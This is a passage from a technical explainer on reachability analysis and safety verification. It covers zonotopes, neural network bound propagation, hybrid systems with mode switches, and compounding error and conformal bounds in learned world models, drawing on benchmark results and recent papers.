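The method depends on A staying the same at every step. A disturbance that is three steps old has gone through A three times, regardless of when it occurred, so one set V can represent every disturbance of that age. If the matrix changes from step to step, disturbances of the same age have gone through different products of matrices. The program then has to either follow each old disturbance separately, which gets slower with every step, or multiply the accumulated sum S by the newest matrix, which brings back wrapping.

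Another reason nonlinear systems lose the advantage is that the effects of the starting state and the disturbance can no longer be computed separately and added. For example, if a system squares the sum of its state x and disturbance w, the result is (x + w)² = x² + 2xw + w², and the middle term depends on both. Many tools therefore approximate the dynamics near the current set with a linear rule and add a bound on the error. They need a new matrix at each step, and the error bound depends on the size of the whole set. For smooth dynamics, the bound grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples it. Any overestimate of the set therefore makes the next step's overestimate larger, and beyond some width the computed set can blow up within a few steps.

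Polynomial zonotopes reduce this error by adding terms that contain products of the coefficients, such as a₁a₂h or a₁²k, where h and k are vectors. Like Taylor models, they can describe curved sets and square a set without losing track of which values occur together. However, the number of terms rises quickly. Squaring an expression with 20 terms can produce 210. Checking the set against an unsafe region also becomes hard, because the program has to find the largest value of a polynomial. In practice, the program encloses the set in an ordinary zonotope for this check or divides the set into smaller pieces.

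### Bounds through a neural network

Each layer of a neural network applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a program passes a box through the network and encloses the result in a new box after each layer, wrapping can occur within a single time step.

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, calculated how much wrapping widens the box for layers that only rotate or reflect their input and have no ReLU. With n numbers per layer, each layer widens the box by a factor of about 0.8√n. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after ten layers the computed box is about a billion times as wide as at the start, while the smallest box around the true set is only about 8 times as wide. Their theorem is stated for every sequence of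 such layers, but the proof works only for randomly chosen ones. For example, a layer that only swaps coordinates causes no wrapping.

Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which in effect stores the set as a zonotope. It is exact on the linear part of each layer. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the method approximates the ReLU with a straight line and adds one generator to the zonotope to cover the error. They also bound the computer's rounding errors, which to their knowledge no earlier method for certifying networks did.

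When the network is a controller, boxes also cause the dependency problem. Suppose a network has learned roughly u = −0.7x in the running example, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, and there is no disturbance. The real system then follows x(next) = 0.5x, so every deviation halves at each step. But if the program stores x and u as separate intervals, the computed width grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 per step. Adding the controller therefore makes the bound worse, even though it stabilises the system.

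A method called CROWN keeps track of how u depends on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least z and at most 0.75(z + 1). CROWN works backwards from the network's output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's values and replaces each value with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight. It repeats this layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the network's input that enclose the output. In the running example, the result might be that u lies within 0.05 of −0.7x. Then x(next) lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the bound settles at 0.1.

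However, the gap between the lines grows with the range of inputs. A wider range also makes more ReLUs uncertain, and both effects make the next set wider still. A loop that is easy to verify from a small starting set can therefore be impossible to verify from a larger one.

The benefit also disappears if the program turns CROWN's result back into a box before the next step. Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that tools combining Taylor models with CROWN typically make this conversion between the network and the rest of the system. Their tool, DiffReach, passes on the linear functions instead.

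### One step at a time or several at once

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of covering a horizon. Concrete reachability computes a box at each step, starting from the previous box. Symbolic reachability treats several steps as a single problem and computes a box only at the end. This gives tighter bounds because it avoids the error added by enclosing the intermediate sets in boxes, but the problem grows with every step it includes.

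Their implementation solves these problems as mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can describe a ReLU network exactly but are slow to solve. Forward analysis of a cart with four state variables took 2 to 3 seconds for 20 steps. A simple car model, also with four variables, took 19 to 49 minutes for 50 steps, depending on network size. A rotating rigid body with six variables took around two hours for only ten steps.

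Akinwande and colleagues shortened the car's proof by working backwards through the last three steps. They computed which states could still reach an unsafe state and which were certain to reach the goal, then compared both sets with the forward set after 47 steps. The two checks together took about 9 to 13 minutes. For the rigid body, the same strategy about doubled the time needed for the complete proof.

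For larger networks, CROWN can also treat several steps as one long network. Nath and colleagues did this for the entire horizon. They put the verification limit at a few hundred neurons and kept their controller to at most 100, because the long network contains a copy of the controller for every step.

Shen and Chou compared joint and stepwise bounds over ten steps of a randomly initialised network with three layers of 96 neurons. Treating all the steps together gave only slightly tighter bounds than DiffReach, which works step by step, and DiffReach was about 100 times faster. Much of that speed may come from running on a graphics processor. The small difference in tightness suggests that a stepwise program that keeps linear relations can get most of the benefit of symbolic reachability, at least over short horizons.

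### How tight are the current tools?

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, a tool that uses interval bounds, on a quadrotor's equations over a horizon of ten. The two tools took about the same time, but in some settings up to 95 per cent of immrax's runs ended in infinitely large sets. immrax's bounds were still very loose after the starting set was divided into 64 parts.

DiffReach also handled six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, computing 100 steps (2 seconds of flight) in 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 random simulations. Random simulations can't reach every extreme, so the true excess is probably below 37 per cent. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the ranges for its tip position after 100 steps were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the simulated ones. Dividing the starting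 set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4.

These horizons are short, and Shen and Chou also tested longer ones on a single quadrotor. They measured the ratio of the computed set's volume to that of the simulated states. For a learned model that advances in discrete steps, the median ratio rose only from 1.3 at the standard horizon to 1.9 at five times that horizon. For a neural controller acting on the quadrotor's continuous equations, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6. An excess of only 28 per cent in each of 12 variables is enough to produce a ratio of 18.6. The more serious problem is that 42 per cent of the runs became unstable, and the medians exclude every run whose set became infinitely large. Dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the unstable share to 24 per cent and the ratio to 6.2.

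The broadest comparison is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition in which research groups run their tools on agreed benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on linear dynamics covers eight benchmarks and two tools, CORA and JuliaReach. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers seven benchmarks and six tools.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks for systems with neural network controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the physical system with CROWN for the network, while JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. Immrax uses intervals or polytopes with CROWN. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but most of the benchmark controllers update only at fixed time steps, so its proofs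 for those benchmarks apply to slightly different systems.

CORA, a current tool, verified 14 of the 23 problems in the 12 benchmarks, one of them only from a reduced starting set. It found a genuine violation in seven and reached no result in the other two. The table shows some of these results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Controller updates | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
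| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | verified | 3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | verified | 5 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | verified | 8 s |
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 20 s | 20 | verified | 9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | verified | 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | verified from a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | unknown | 6 s |
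| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unknown | 95 s |

CORA took 5 seconds for 30 steps of attitude control, while Akinwande and colleagues' method took about two hours for ten steps of a similar system. The comparison is rough because the controllers and computers were different, but it shows that moving a set forward takes much less computing time than solving an optimisation problem for each bound.

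The number of variables does not explain the failures. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables and strongly nonlinear dynamics, but not the docking spacecraft, which has four variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulated spacecraft seemed stable while the computed set exploded. Without the controller, trajectories that start close together would drift apart only slowly, so the explosion probably comes from the bounds on the network and how they interact with the motion.

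The starting set is also very wide, with each position coordinate between 70 and 106. The safety rule limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Some starting states are already within 2 per cent of that limit, so even a modest overestimate would make the proof fail.

For the pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting range of every variable to 40 per cent of the original. There are four variables, so the proof covers only 2.6 per cent of the original starting set's volume.

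Changing the controller can help more than changing the set shape. In one benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle under two controllers of the same size, one trained by standard reinforcement learning on single points and the other trained on whole sets of states. CORA could verify the first only by repeatedly dividing the starting set, which took 412 seconds. It verified the second in 2.3 seconds.

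## What happens when the system can switch between modes?

Predictions get harder when a machine can abruptly change the rule it follows, for example when a gearbox changes gear or a spacecraft's engine cuts out. A hybrid system is a model with a finite number of modes, each with its own continuous motion. A guard is a condition on the state that allows a switch between modes, and a reset is a rule that changes the state when the switch happens.

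A bouncing ball needs only one mode, free flight under gravity, which it re-enters after each bounce. Its state is its height and velocity. The guard is met when the ball is at floor level and moving down. The reset reverses the ball's direction and reduces its speed to, say, 80 per cent of its speed before impact.

If someone drops the ball from a height between 1 and 1.1 metres, it first hits the floor after 0.452 to 0.474 seconds. Between those times the reachable set has two separate pieces, and the prediction has to include both. At 0.46 seconds, the ball is either rising at about 3.5 metres per second or still falling at about 4.5. The range of possible bounce times also widens. The second bounce comes between 1.17 and 1.23 seconds, and by 3.46 seconds the ball may have bounced seven, eight or nine times.

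Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes are convex, meaning they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. A convex set that covers both pieces at 0.46 seconds also contains states between them, such as a ball 4 centimetres above the floor, falling at 0.5 metres per second. No real ball is in that state at that time. This imaginary ball would hit the floor within 0.06 seconds, long before any real ball's second bounce, so the program would have to follow a bounce that can't happen.

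### Computing the crossing

*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The program moves the set forward in the current mode until all of it has crossed the guard. It then computes where the set and the guard intersect, and uses that intersection as the starting set for a new calculation in the next mode. Even simple linear motion often produces an intersection that is far from convex, so a convex enclosure can be much too large.

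Programs also move in small time steps, so several consecutive sets usually touch the guard. With steps of one millisecond, about 23 consecutive sets touch the floor at the ball's first bounce. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that this happens even when the motion heads straight for a single guard. Shorter steps make the prediction within a mode more accurate but produce more pieces at every switch.

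A switch also interrupts the method of Girard, Le Guernic and Maler, which avoids wrapping in linear systems by storing the effects of the starting set and the disturbances separately. Because the guard cuts the combined set and the next mode has a different matrix, the program has to combine the parts and enclose the result, which adds overestimation at every switch.

Zonotopes pose a further problem because the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. In *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets*, Althoff and Krogh avoid computing the intersection by storing a list of zonotopes and defining the set as the points that lie in all of them. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) lists three other strategies for polynomial zonotopes, including enclosing the set in an ordinary zonotope before the intersection, and concludes that the best choice depends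 on the system.

Sometimes a set only grazes a guard, so that part of it crosses and the rest never does. Some programs wait for the whole set to cross and then enclose the crossing in one convex set. This method is fast, but Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hybrid zonotopes* that it may never finish if the set grazes the guard.

### Keeping the pieces apart or merging them

If a program treats every piece as a new starting set, the pieces multiply. *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems* (Duggirala and Bak, 2019) gives the worst case as mᵏ pieces after k switches, where m is the number of sets that touch the guard each time. If m is 23, five switches produce over six million pieces. The real number is usually lower because smaller pieces cross the guard faster. But even if each ambiguous switch only doubles the number of pieces, 20 switches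 produce 1,048,576.

Most programs therefore merge the pieces that just made the same switch, using a box, a convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them all) or a polytope with faces in fixed directions. Some merge them in several clusters to limit the extra space this adds. The merged set is still sound, but the extra space can touch guards that no real trajectory reaches. This creates new pieces, which merging was meant to reduce, and the program merges them again. In *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time*, Frehse (2015) warns that such errors can accumulate rapidly and cause an explosion in the number of states or prevent the calculation from finishing.

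Splitting the starting set into smaller parts can shorten the time each part takes to cross a guard. If the ball's starting heights are split into ten equal parts, each part takes about 2 milliseconds to finish its first bounce, compared with 22 for the whole set. But the number of parts rises steeply with the number of variables. Splitting the range of each of d variables into m parts gives mᵈ parts, so six variables split ten ways each give a million.

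Cutting also doesn't remove every ambiguity. If some starting states lead to a switch and others do not, some parts will usually contain both kinds. If a disturbance or failure determines when the system switches, even a single starting state can lead to many different switching times.

### Merging first and splitting later

Duggirala and Bak's method merges everything at first and splits only when a merged set touches the unsafe region. The program then goes back to a merge that led there, undoes it or replaces it with two smaller merges, and recomputes the affected part. It reports a violation only if no merge contributed to it.

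Duggirala and Bak tested the method on a gearbox in which a sleeve slides towards a gear and may bounce off it several times before engaging. An earlier competition had used a starting set so small that every trajectory made the same sequence of bounces. They used one with 250 times the area. When they merged all the pieces at every bounce, the excess made it look as if the sleeve could bounce forever. The calculation ran past its one-minute limit, and so did SpaceEx, an established tool.

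For this test, they split a merged set whenever it could make more than one kind of switch. The calculation took 10 to 18 seconds with most settings. It showed that the sleeve engages within about 0.31 seconds and, in the worst case, bounces seven times. None of 100 random simulations had revealed that many bounces.

The second test was a spacecraft approaching a satellite. If the engine fails, the spacecraft must drift past without entering a 10-by-10-metre square around the satellite. The failure can happen at any time between 70 − r and 70 + r, so a larger r means a less certain switching time. The model has six variables, and its motion is linear in every mode. The table shows the largest r for which each method could prove safety within a minute.

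| Method | Largest r |
|---|---|
| SpaceEx, merging into a convex hull | about 30 |
| SpaceEx, merging only while the error stays small | about 55 |
| Merging first and splitting later | 70, the full range |

SpaceEx might have reached a larger r with more time and finer settings. It also covers every moment, whereas Duggirala and Bak's program checks only at fixed time steps, so the spacecraft could in principle cross the forbidden square between two checks. They repeated the proof with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With the shortest steps, consecutive sets near the satellite overlap, which makes such a crossing unlikely but does not rule it out. Rendezvous remains a standard test, and *ARCH-COMP25 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff, 2025) includes a version of it among the competition's benchmarks.

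### Storing all the pieces in one set

A hybrid zonotope describes many separate pieces at once. Besides the usual generators, it has binary generators, whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1. It can also include linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1 and b is either −1 or 1, the values of a + 3b form two intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4.

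Each additional binary generator can double the number of pieces, so 20 generators can describe over a million. Bird and colleagues use these generators to compute exact reachable sets for linear hybrid systems that move in discrete steps. The size of the description grows only linearly with the horizon, even though the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

This solves the storage problem, but checking whether the set touches an unsafe region can still take exponential time because the program has to search through combinations of binary coefficients. Bird and colleagues shorten the search by removing combinations that describe empty pieces.

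Neural networks with ReLUs branch in the same way, because each ReLU has one linear mode for negative inputs and another for positive ones. A ReLU can split the set if its input could be either negative or positive. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network of n ReLUs exactly with 4n ordinary generators, n binary generators and 3n equations.

In a control loop, the network acts at every step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) gives a formula for the set of states from which such a loop can reach a given target. For a controller with 100 ReLUs and a horizon of 50 steps, the formula gives at least 5,000 binary generators.

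A ReLU needs a binary generator only if the sign of its input is undecided, so Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, count only those ReLUs. In their example, a small network with 4 memory units models two carts connected by springs and dampers, and another with 8 models the controller. The number of undecided ReLUs rose from 3 at step 2 to 5, 6 and then 9 at step 5, only 0.4 seconds after the start. Nine binary generators can describe up to 512 pieces.

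Zhang and Xu limit the number of binary generators to keep longer calculations manageable. They describe the most important undecided ReLUs exactly and enclose the graph of each of the others in a triangle. They measure a ReLU's importance by the area of the triangle it would need, which is pq/2 for an input between −p and q. The area is 1.5 for an input between −1 and 3 but only about 0.2 for one between −0.1 and 3.9, although both ranges are equally wide.

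In the cart example, a limit of nine gives the exact sets and a limit of two gives over-approximations. Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger. But if the limit stays fixed while the number of undecided ReLUs grows with the horizon, the program has to use triangles for more of them, and the computed sets become over-approximations again.

### What no algorithm can decide

Whether a hybrid system can ever reach a given mode is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. This is true even for some systems with very simple motion, such as rectangular hybrid automata, in which each variable changes at a rate between two fixed limits and each guard compares single variables with constants. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) examines whether the problem becomes decidable when the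 mode must be reached within a fixed time.

| Type of system | Unlimited time | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| Linear hybrid automata, whose guards can also compare variables with each other | undecidable | undecidable |
| Rectangular automata | undecidable | undecidable |
| Rectangular automata whose variables decrease only through resets | undecidable | decidable |
| Rectangular automata that reset a variable whenever its rate limits change | decidable | decidable |

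A fixed period doesn't always help, because infinitely many switches can fit into it. In the bouncing ball model, each flight after the first bounce lasts 80 per cent as long as the one before. A ball dropped from 1 metre therefore bounces infinitely often in about 4.1 seconds.

Brihaye and colleagues use the same effect to build a rectangular automaton that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer that can in principle run any program. The automaton starts the machine's steps at times 0, 3/4, 15/16 and so on, which lets any number of steps fit into one time unit. It stores the counters in its variables and reaches the target mode if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every automaton of this type whether it reaches its target within one time unit.

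Safety proofs over finite horizons are still possible, because a sound tool can report "unknown" for cases it cannot settle. The construction also depends on perfect precision. By the twentieth step, the variables that store the counters are smaller than 10⁻¹², so even a tiny disturbance would destroy the information in them.

Many real controllers can switch only at fixed clock ticks, which limits the number of switches within a finite horizon. For rectangular automata, this limit makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm can encode every possible sequence of switches as a formula about sums of real numbers and check whether the formula has a solution.

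The calculation can still take far too long. For rectangular automata whose variables decrease only through resets, Brihaye and colleagues prove that the system can reach any mode reachable within the period using a limited number of switches, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of transitions in the model. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

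## How fast do errors grow in a model learned from data?

Most of the calculations so far began with known equations. Engineers often have no accurate equations for a machine, such as a robot that handles cloth, so they train a neural network on recordings of its behaviour. The network takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state. Such a network is one kind of world model, a description of how actions change the environment.

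To predict several steps ahead, a program repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as the next input, producing a rollout. From the second step on, the input is already slightly wrong, and even a perfect model would carry that error forward. The network also tends to be less accurate on such inputs, because it learned from real states, and a predicted state may be one that never occurs. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) call these inputs "fake" in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. For example, a predicted robot hand might sink slightly into a table, and no recording shows what happens next. The following prediction is then likely to be even further from the training data, so the one-step error can itself grow during the rollout.

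### A bound on the compounding error

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the error recursion that also covers random systems. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem makes three assumptions:

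- For every state and every action, the model's distribution for the next state is within ε of the true one.
- The model and the real system both have finite Lipschitz constants.
- Both start from the same distribution and receive the same fixed sequence of actions.

After n steps, the predicted and real distributions are then at most ε·(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) apart, where L is the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants.

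The proof uses a mixed prediction that follows the real system for n − 1 steps and the model for the last one. In the last step, the mixed prediction and the model's full rollout apply the same model to different inputs, so that step multiplies the distance between them by at most the model's constant. The mixed prediction and the real system start the last step from the same distribution, so they end it at most ε apart. Adding the two bounds gives the recursion with the model's constant. Using the model for the first n − 1 steps and the real system for the last gives the same recursion with the system's constant. Both bounds hold, so the error is at most the smaller of the two.

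The first version needs the limit ε to hold only at states the real system visits, which is where recordings come from, while the second needs it to hold at the states the model predicts, including states the real system never visits. The theorem assumes that ε holds everywhere, but a test on recorded states cannot establish that.

The bound is tight. If the system multiplies its state by L and the model does the same but adds ε, the error after n steps equals the bound.

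A very smooth model can still give a useless bound, even though the smaller constant counts, because it cannot match a system that stretches distances. Suppose the real rule is x(next) = 1.2x and the model's is 0.9x. While x stays between −10 and 10, the one-step error can be as large as 3, and the bound settles at 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Two numbers in that range are never more than 20 apart, so a bound of 30 gives no information. Asadi, Misra and Littman found the same trade-off on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. They trained models with different limits on the size of the network's weights, then trained a controller inside each model. When they tried the controllers on the original task, an intermediate limit worked best.

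The assumption of fixed actions fails when a controller reacts to the state, because the controller will choose different actions in the rollout and in reality. L then has to describe the system and controller together. For random systems, the Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can be small even when rare errors are large.

### Experiments with stable and unstable systems

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested what makes errors grow. They mainly used linear systems with three state variables and set all the eigenvalues in each system to the same value. Disturbances eventually die out if that value is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They trained networks on 100 trajectories with random actions and measured the squared error at each step on a separate set of 100.

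For stable systems, the error soon leveled off. The error was much larger when the eigenvalue was close to 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

The theorem doesn't necessarily predict that the error levels off. Although these matrices have eigenvalues of 0.5, their other entries allow a single step to stretch the largest coordinate difference by a factor of up to 2.5. With L = 2.5, the bound after 20 steps is about 60 million times the one-step error. The real error stays small because the stretching does not repeat at every step. As with the rotating square, a different measure of distance would give a value of L below 1.

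The random actions had the second-largest effect. Without them, the error was about 100 times smaller, because each trajectory responded to them in its own random way, which no model could learn. More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 variables made little difference unless the matrix also stretched states more, in which case the error rose quickly.

Lambert and colleagues also studied three simulated robots and recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a walking four-legged robot. The type of network that predicted best varied between robots. In many of the simulated tasks, the error grew and then levelled off or grew slowly, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear systems, always predicting zero gave errors comparable to the neural network's. The states of a stable system stay within a limited range,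 so even a prediction that contains no information about the system's current state can have a bounded error.

### Three ways to slow the growth

One remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts. During training, the model predicts from its own earlier outputs and is penalised for deviating from the recorded trajectory, so it learns to handle the errors it typically makes. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) applies this to a latent world model, which compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers (the latent state), predicts future latent states and decodes them. On a standard chaotic equation, the method lengthened the time before the error crossed a set threshold. But a model that predicted the observations directly stayed below the threshold for just as long with the same training budget. Part of the gain may therefore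 come from repairing a weakness that compression introduced.

Another remedy is to predict several steps at once. Asadi, Kim and colleagues train a separate function for each number of steps up to a maximum H. The five-step function, for example, takes the real starting state and five actions and outputs the state after the fifth action, so no function receives a predicted state as input. Their bound on the resulting error in the estimated total reward has two terms. For H = 8, the multi-step model reduces the first term from 28 times a constant to 7 times that constant. The second term, which reflects the difficulty of learning from longer action sequences, stays the same.

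Training takes H times as much computation, although the total running time in the experiments less than doubled. On three simulated control tasks with a maximum of eight steps, controllers trained with the multi-step model did as well as or better than those trained with a one-step model. Longer horizons are harder, because with two possible actions there are 256 sequences of eight actions but over a million sequences of 20. Direct prediction also can't remove instability in the system itself. In the running example, where x grows by 20 per cent per step, 16 steps multiply any error in the measured starting value by about 18, whichever model is used.

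The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and restart them often from recorded states. Lambert and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the benefit of a model, which is to anticipate the future. *DRILL* (2026) measured the trade-off by training robot controllers on imagined rollouts of different lengths and scoring them on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. The table compares an existing method, WMPO, with two versions of DRILL, which trains the world model to improve the controller rather than to reproduce the camera image.

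| Steps per rollout | WMPO | DRILL-VWI | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |

WMPO did best with the shortest rollouts and DRILL-IMG did best with 100 steps, so the useful rollout length depends heavily on how the model was trained. All three methods did worse at 200 steps than at 100. WMPO's images had lower pixel error, but DRILL-IMG predicted task progress better, so average image error is a poor guide to which model will give useful long rollouts.

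*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other remedies and concludes that none of them eliminates compounding error.

### Long rollouts and short certificates

Some current world models are useful over long rollouts. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts gave better robot controllers throughout the tested range, probably because the controller is rewarded only for completing the task and is more likely to complete it in a longer rollout. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compares a quadrotor model's rollout error with its error when given the true state at every step. The gap between the two errors was much smaller for the paper's latent model than for a baseline.

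*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also argues for long rollouts. It uses 100 models together instead of the usual handful, and it normalises the numbers inside each network. The normalisation limits how far the average prediction can move in one step, so a rollout can drift from its starting point only linearly, not exponentially. However, limiting how far the prediction moves does not limit how wrong it is. The paper bounds the error by the size of the prediction plus the size of the true state, which would hold for any prediction.

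*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models in simple simulated environments and also found that long rollouts fail. MoSim's errors started low but grew exponentially with the horizon. The other three models' errors grew less, possibly because the models gradually lost information about the starting state and fell back on general knowledge of the environment. If so, this is the same harmless-looking levelling off that Lambert and colleagues saw.

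In generated video, drift appears as shifting colours, growing blur or objects that stop responding correctly to actions. *LongForcing* (2026) points out that training on short clips can't penalise failures that start after the clips end. If the clips last 20 steps and the colours begin to shift at step 60, training does not discourage the shift. Researchers measure drift in different ways, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes, so horizons from different papers are hard to compare.

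*ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) tested how well planning works in unfamiliar states. The test episodes of a simple navigation task were split into two halves by distance from the training data. A planner using LeWM, a recent latent model, reached the goal in 74.8 per cent of the more familiar episodes and 41.2 per cent of the others. The paper's own training method raised these figures to 87.0 and 61.0 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may be because the unfamiliar episodes are also harder.

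Flagging unfamiliar states would help, but it can be hard to do reliably. *World Action Verifier* (2026) warns that a model's own uncertainty estimates, including those based on disagreement between several models, are least reliable in regions with little data. Fang and colleagues found a related problem in a block-pushing task. They scored each episode by its distance from the training data and checked how often a failed episode scored higher than a successful one. This happened 76 per cent of the time when they measured distance in the image features from which the network forms its latent state, but 44 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when they measured it in the latent state that the planner used.

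Horizons with a guaranteed error bound are much shorter. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system from the early 2010s that controlled cooling in a data centre. It summarised about 100 temperature readings in ten or fewer numbers and calculated an error bound before each prediction. The bound was a few per cent for conditions similar to its measurements. Outside them it rose to about ten per cent, and after tens of seconds the system flagged its predictions as untrustworthy. Ghosh knows of no learned world model that can flag its own limits in this way, but the paper is a position paper with placeholders for some citations, so it is weak evidence that no such model exists. Even the data-centre bound held only "at high confidence", and its constants had to be measured again for each new building.

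### Average error, probability and proof

Three claims about a drone's world model can sound similar:

- Over 50 steps, its predictions were wrong by 2 centimetres on average in testing.
- With 95 per cent probability, its predictions will stay within 10 centimetres of the drone for all 50 steps.
- Its predictions will stay within 40 centimetres of the drone for all 50 steps, whatever happens within the stated limits.

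The first claim describes past tests and gives no information about the largest error. Safety assurance needs explicit limits on uncertainty and explicit operating assumptions. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that these often lie outside the world model itself.

Conformal prediction can support the second claim for any network. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded flights that were not used in training. For each flight, the engineer runs the model from the same starting state and notes the largest error over the 50 steps. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors is the bound. If the next flight comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no bigger than the bound. Formally, the guarantee assumes that the flights are exchangeable, meaning that any order of all 100 is equally likely.

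Errors are usually larger late in a flight, so a single error bound for all steps is too loose for the early ones. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a method that gives each step its own weight and calibrates on whole flights. For 95 per cent confidence over 100 steps, this takes at least 19 recorded flights. Calibrating every step separately and adding up the chances of failure would take at least 1,999, because each step would need 99.95 per cent confidence.

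The 95 per cent is an average over all flights. If every failure happens in strong wind, the bound can be wrong on every windy day and still satisfy the guarantee. A worst-case calculation that starts from such a bound also gives only a probabilistic guarantee. For example, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the one-step error of a latent model and then computes reachable sets from that bound, so the sets are only as certain as the bound.

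### Why a new controller can break the guarantee

A new controller chooses different actions and visits different states, so its flights don't come from the same distribution as the old ones. The bound can then fail even though neither the network nor the physics has changed.

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested a released world model on 192 one-step recordings from a real robot arm. The model made larger errors when the arm moved further. They calibrated an error bound to hold 90 per cent of the time on a mix of mostly small movements, then tested it on a mix of mostly large ones. With the strongest shift between the two mixes, the bound held only 55.0 per cent of the time.

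Giving more weight to the calibration recordings that were more common under the new mix restored coverage to 90.9 per cent. The bound was about 8 per cent wider than the same method gave when the two mixes were identical. However, the weighting reduced the effective number of calibration samples from 500 to about 73. The experiment was also an easy case, because both mixes drew on the same 192 recordings. A new controller may reach states that no recording contains, and weighting cannot correct for those.

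The weights multiply over a whole trajectory. If the new controller is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose each action in a recorded flight, that flight gets a weight of about 600 million after 50 steps. A few flights can then dominate the calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says such weights have been hard to calculate, particularly for systems with many variables, and that this has held back practical use.

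Using the bound can change the data. If an automated car leaves more room because its predictions are uncertain, other drivers will react differently from those in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore alternates between calibrating the bound and collecting new data with the resulting controller until both stabilize. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a more cautious form of conformal prediction that allows for some change in the data, but this helps only if the engineer knows how large the change could be.

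### What a worst-case bound needs

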